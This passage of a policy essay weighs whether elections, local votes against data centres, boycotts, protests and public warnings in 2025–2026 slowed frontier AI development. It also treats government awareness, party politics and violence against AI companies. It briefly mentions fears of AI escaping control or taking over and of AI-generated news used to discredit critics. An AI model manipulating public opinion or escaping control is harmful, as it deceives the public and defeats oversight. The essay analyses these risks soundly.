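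The same caution applies to groups that favour regulation. Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who support AI and data-centre rules, won all six of its races, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That is less impressive in a year when Democrats won nearly everywhere. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for their position on AI, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better.

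### How many votes did AI decide?

Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said AI ranked last in his post-election survey of what drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Different questions probably explain most of the gap, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as decisive. Even in the second poll, more people cited other issues, including corruption and the cost of living.

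Journalists also disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters" in the magazine's ratings of every member of Congress. This seemingly stronger evidence means little without knowing how many Republican boosters in similar seats survived. Republicans are generally keener on data centres than Democrats, so any swing against the party would remove a lot of boosters.

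Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the same event as Buchanan that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than anger about any one thing AI had done. If he is right, AI contributed to a mood that helped Democrats, and a poll about separate issues would largely miss that effect.

### From votes to laws

Congress may pass stronger AI laws even if AI decided few votes. The morning after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. He predicts a law early in 2027 with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

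The president can still veto a bill. To override him, 56 Democratic senators would need 11 Republican votes, and 261 Democratic representatives would need 29. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because he hates losing and because AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. But Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests he would at least resist a law that slowed development.

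Congress had already responded to pressure over AI once. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Governors of both parties, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had opposed it. The vote left California and New York free to pass their laws on frontier developers later that year, but those laws don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

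AI companies may become harder to resist. Barnett expects their political power to grow with their wealth and warns that they could use their own AI systems to win public support for continued development. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. In the midterms, industry spending won few close races. That is evidence that spending can fail while the public is hostile, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which people depend on AI at work or get medical treatments from it.

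### The votes on data centres

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres across ten states on 3 November, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of them (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

Some of the measures changed zoning rules, some challenged a decision to rezone a particular site, and some amended a city's charter. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts 13 states with a direct vote instead of ten. It reports that ten Ohio cities and villages amended their charters with the support of Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, and that in several more than 70% voted in favour. Some towns were rejecting a specific project, while others had seen what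 happened to their neighbours and acted before a developer arrived.

Voters opposed data centres for mostly local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction, and Mahoney adds pollution. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans saw officials close schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. These are good reasons to oppose a data centre, but opposing one for these reasons isn't the same as opposing superintelligence.

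State governments may do more than towns can. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centres. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Maine's, Hannah Pingree, have both called for statewide pauses on construction. Democrats also won control of Georgia's Public Service Commission for the first time since 1996. The commission regulates electricity prices, so it can influence who pays for the power stations that data centres need.

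### Slower AI, or the same AI somewhere else?

A company that can't build in one town can try another. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre that would have used the city's water. Residents protected their water supply, but the developer went ahead on the same site, which lay outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needs much less water.

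Statewide moratoria are harder to avoid, especially if several large states adopt them at once. Hashim reports that the day after the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term moratoria "potentially affecting about 45% of planned US data center capacity expansion". Affected projects could still go ahead later or in another state.

An example with partly invented numbers shows what this could mean for frontier development. Suppose American companies planned to double their computing power in a year, from 100 units to 200, but moratoria blocked 45 of the new units. They would end the year with 155. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, the trend Scher and colleagues used, researchers would make up the shortfall in about twelve weeks. If the companies also rebuilt two-thirds of the blocked capacity elsewhere on time, they would end the year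 with 185 units and make up the shortfall in less than four weeks.

The true delay could be longer, because researchers need chips to find better methods. It could also be shorter, because a company with too few chips can serve fewer customers to protect its training runs. A shortage of computing power therefore doesn't necessarily slow the work that campaigners against superintelligence fear most. Zuckerberg proposed that most computing power go to customers, but a shortage might even push companies to do the opposite.

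Moving data centres abroad could also make a later slowdown harder to enforce. If American moratoria spread chips across many more countries, inspectors would have more places to search and more governments would have to join any agreement. Campaigners who want a treaty therefore have reason to prefer a national cap, or monitoring of existing sites, to local bans.

### Staff, customers and investors

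The employees' statement in July probably had more influence on companies than any march. When Amodei proposed limits on speed in September, he called his goal "pacing the frontier", borrowing the statement's name. But Amodei had signed the statement himself, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. The statement therefore reflected what some executives already wanted, as well as pressure from their staff.

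Customers have changed a company's conduct at least once. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon just after the government had cut off Anthropic for refusing to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance. Many users deleted the ChatGPT app, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the agreement, and OpenAI added wording to it against domestic surveillance.

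That is good evidence that consumers can influence how companies sell AI, but weak evidence that they can slow its development, because many of the people who left one frontier company went to another. A boycott meant to slow development would have to persuade customers to stop paying for frontier models altogether, or to switch only to a company that had slowed down.

Investors mostly push against a slowdown. Axios reports that a record one-third of American wealth is in shares, whose prices now depend heavily on expectations about AI. Many households would therefore lose money if a slowdown lowered those prices. Shareholders who wanted a slowdown would often lack the votes, since Zuckerberg controls Meta and Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders on most matters. Large investors have a better chance of getting companies to improve security, which also protects the value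 of their shares.

### When something frightening happens

The clearest slowdown of 2026 followed an accident, the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Frightening news also moved the government in April, when Anthropic's disclosure of what its Mythos model could do to software pushed the Trump administration into what Axios calls "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper".

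No campaign group caused either event. Campaigners may still have affected the response, because people interpret an accident using ideas they already have. Many had heard for years that AI might escape its makers, so they had an explanation ready in July. Otherwise, more of them might have treated the break-in as an ordinary computer security failure.

Politicians can use a warning quickly. Alexandr Wang posted his essay "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November. By the next day, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) was quoting Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of "the catastrophic consequences of inaction" before Congress regulated the industry. She called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. A senior executive's warning was especially useful to supporters of a ban because nobody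 could dismiss him as an outsider who did not understand the technology.

The essay had produced no law by early December. None of the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI then before Congress included a ban. The Sanders–Casar bill does, but it was already two months old when Wang wrote. Twelve days is too short to judge his influence on legislation. A better sign will be whether members who did not already favour a ban cite him when Congress debates AI next year.

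### Was pressure the cause?

Campaigners quickly claimed success after the midterms. Two days after the vote, Kleinman (2026) announced in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". He heads US policy at the Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in believing this. The companies themselves cite other causes.

Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down were faster AI progress and the Hugging Face incident, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. He mentions a need for public deliberation, but as a use for the extra time rather than a reason to slow down. Most Americans have said for some time that AI is moving too fast, but no federal ban or pause has passed.

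People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones. Company leaders have little to gain from admitting that they gave in to protesters, and they may also act early to avoid a harsher law. So it helps to ask what we would see if public pressure were an important cause.

One way to test whether public pressure matters is to see whether companies change course after large protests, hostile polls or lost elections. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, before the Hugging Face attack and before any AI protest had drawn more than a few hundred people. OpenAI's pause followed the attack, and both Amodei's September essay and Altman's promise of outside evaluators came before the midterms. Anthropic announced its delayed training run after them, on 30 November, but that is one case, and other things had also changed by then.

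The companies' concessions suggest that expert opinion influenced them more than street protest did, though protests may have made the experts' requests look moderate. Protesters asked for a freeze, or for a pause on frontier development if all the major companies agreed. The companies offered embedded evaluators and short delays, which resemble what safety researchers and staff had been discussing.

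Private records would be better evidence of whether public pressure works. If emails or board minutes showed an executive arguing for a delay because of a poll, campaigners could fairly claim some credit. Soviet records of this kind strengthened the case that peace protests influenced Gorbachev. Lawsuits against AI companies may eventually produce similar documents, and embedded evaluators might learn why a company changed its plans.

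To measure how pressure affects legislators, researchers could use comparison groups. They might repeat Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment in Congress, with constituents calling a randomly chosen half of the undecided members. They could also compare new members whose districts had a fight over a data centre with members of the same party from similar districts that didn't. If the two groups voted differently on frontier AI, and not only on electricity prices, that would suggest that local anger about data centres extends to AI itself.

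To test whether local votes against data centres slow AI development, researchers could follow each affected project for several years and record whether the developer cancelled it, delayed it or moved it elsewhere. If total computing power and the dates of major training runs stayed on trend, the votes would have moved frontier development without slowing it. The usual method, comparing towns that narrowly approved a restriction with towns that narrowly rejected one, would not work here because data centre opponents won 40 of 41 votes, often by large margins, which leaves almost no narrow defeats to study.

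The evidence so far is consistent with the public having a modest influence. Faster progress and the July attack explain the companies' actions reasonably well, even if protest had no effect, but voters have clearly affected local construction. Public concern may also have made it safer for executives to call for a slowdown, though nobody has measured this.

### How governments might wake up to advanced AI

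Drawing attention to superintelligence could also make governments race harder. One argument from people who work on AI safety starts with three ways public and political alarm might slow AI development.

| Route | What people fear | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| General worries | Job losses, deepfakes, harm to children, fraud | The coalition may limit how companies use AI but not how they develop it |
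| Existential risk | AI itself escaping control | Leaders may decide that a rival country is the greater danger |
| National security | Superintelligence threatening the state, whoever builds it | Leaders may think that they can win, or that a rival is cheating in secret |

People don't need to believe in superintelligence to press for slower AI development. Parents, privacy campaigners and workers who fear for their jobs could form an alliance, with people worried about extinction as a small part of it, and win rules that slow companies down. Such an alliance works best while governments treat AI as one issue among many, because they often override ordinary domestic objections once they see a matter as one of national survival.

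The existential route to slowing AI requires politicians to see AI itself as the threat. An accident might persuade them, or a president might become frightened. But an accident can also lead people to blame criminals, China or careless engineers. The remedy depends on who is blamed, and in some cases it could be to build better AI faster. Campaigners who want a slowdown would therefore have to explain the danger before an accident and have trusted people ready to speak in the days after it, while people still disagree about what it means.

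On the security route, officials conclude that any superintelligence would endanger their country, even one built at home. They might then sign a verified treaty, or threaten to sabotage any country that tried to build one. But the same concern for security can easily lead them to race instead, if they doubt that they could detect a rival's hidden data centre or think their own data centres are safe from attack.

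The main claim is that risk may rise before it falls as governments come to understand superintelligence. A government that barely thinks about superintelligence might still slow AI development because of concerns about jobs or extinction. A government that partly understands superintelligence sees it as a decisive weapon, fears that a rival will get it first and speeds up development. This dangerous middle stage has been called a "valley of doom". Only a government that also understands how easily it could lose control of superintelligence has a strong reason to stop.

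Whether to raise the alarm then depends on how likely the government is to get across the valley. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the government stays largely unaware, 40% if it gets stuck in the valley and 5% if it reaches the other side. Raising the alarm lowers the risk only if the chance of getting across is more than about 57%. If the risk with an unaware government were already 40%, raising the alarm could only help.

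Security officials can choose restraint when they understand how an arms race endangers them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, partly because each saw that building more defences would provoke the other to build more missiles. Earlier, in 1946, the United States had proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the two countries didn't trust each other enough to agree, and an arms race followed.

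"Awareness" is a crude measure because it combines knowing that superintelligence is possible, caring about it and fearing the right thing. Parts of the same government can also be at different points. Trump's remark about winning superintelligence places him in or near the valley. The midterms strengthened the general route because many winning candidates campaigned on electricity prices and the cost of living.

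The valley is the best reason for campaigners to be careful about how they describe the danger. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' statement, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Campaigners who stress only how powerful superintelligence will be may help push governments toward this. If they also stress loss of control and offer a way to check what China is doing, they give frightened governments an alternative to racing.

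### Party politics

AI could become an issue on which people follow their party. Climate change is the usual example. In 1997, American Democrats and Republicans differed by about four percentage points on whether global warming had begun to have effects, but by 2008 the gap was over thirty. Newsweek's ratings show the beginnings of a similar split on data centres. On a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), Republicans in Congress average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

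On safety, regulation, jobs and national security, however, the two parties' averages were close. Lopsided votes in Ohio also suggest that many Republican voters dislike data centres even if their representatives don't. Republicans may now be more likely to see AI safety as the other side's cause, because Democrats have won so heavily while campaigning against data centres. Campaigners can reduce this risk by recruiting Republican sponsors early. They will need those sponsors anyway for any law that requires Republican votes in the Senate, and perhaps Trump's signature.

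### Threats and violence

Some people who believe that AI will kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to the protest group Stop AI. In April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Attacks harm their victims, make companies more secretive, and give opponents an easy way to discredit peaceful critics. Violent protests also reduced votes for the protesters' own side in the 1968 US presidential election.

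The usual reply is that warnings should not stop because someone might misuse them. Hinton, Christiano and senior staff at frontier companies give some of the starkest warnings, and these would continue even if campaigners were silenced. In the 2025 case, Stop AI members had warned the police and the companies about the man after he renounced nonviolence. Organised groups can notice and exclude dangerous members, which an anonymous online audience can't do. They can also avoid telling people that disaster is certain, since someone who believes that has less to lose.

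### Rules that miss development

A coalition worried about jobs, deepfakes and electricity bills may win rules on how companies use AI that still leave them free to develop it. The gap between the models companies use internally and those they release could then widen. The public would see slower progress and might worry less, while researchers inside the companies used much stronger models to build the next generation.

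Limits on use can slow development indirectly, because companies fund research partly from revenue. This effect is weak where investors will fund years of losses. Limits on use also give regulators staff and experience that a later law could build on. But a campaign focused on superintelligence should still insist on at least one rule covering how companies train AI and use it internally, even if its allies would settle for less.

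### Punishing the most open companies

A company that discloses an accident or lets evaluators in gives critics more to complain about than a company that does neither. Pressure also works best on companies that already care about safety. If protests slow Anthropic by three months but don't slow a less careful rival, the rival gains ground. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that people also accuse the company of hype and "doomerism" just for talking about risk.

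This worry supports rules that apply to every company, including a duty to disclose accidents, but it is a weak reason to spare open companies from pressure. Anthropic is one of the leading companies, and being frank about the harm it may do doesn't make it harmless. Campaigners can avoid much of the problem by making the same demand of every frontier company and saying publicly which ones refuse. It also helps to ask each company to promise to pause only if its rivals do, so that it won't fall behind them.

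### If the disaster does not come

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where forecasters had issued more false warnings, presumably because residents had learned to ignore them. Some AI campaigners now expect extinction within two years. If no catastrophe has happened by 2029, people may dismiss the next warning even if it is better founded.

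An accurate warning can look like a false alarm. If the chance of an AI takeover were 10% a year, there would still be a 73% chance of three years passing without one. Successful precautions can also make a warning look false. Programmers spent years fixing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and when few failed, many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

Campaigners can protect their credibility by giving probabilities instead of deadlines and by naming developments that should appear first. For example, someone who expects a runaway loop of AI self-improvement could give a date by which they expect AI to do a frontier company's research without human help, and lower their estimate of the danger if that hasn't happened by then. Campaigners who give up certainty may attract less attention in the short run. But a movement that expects to need public trust for ten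 years has more to lose from a failed prediction than one that expects the world to end in two.
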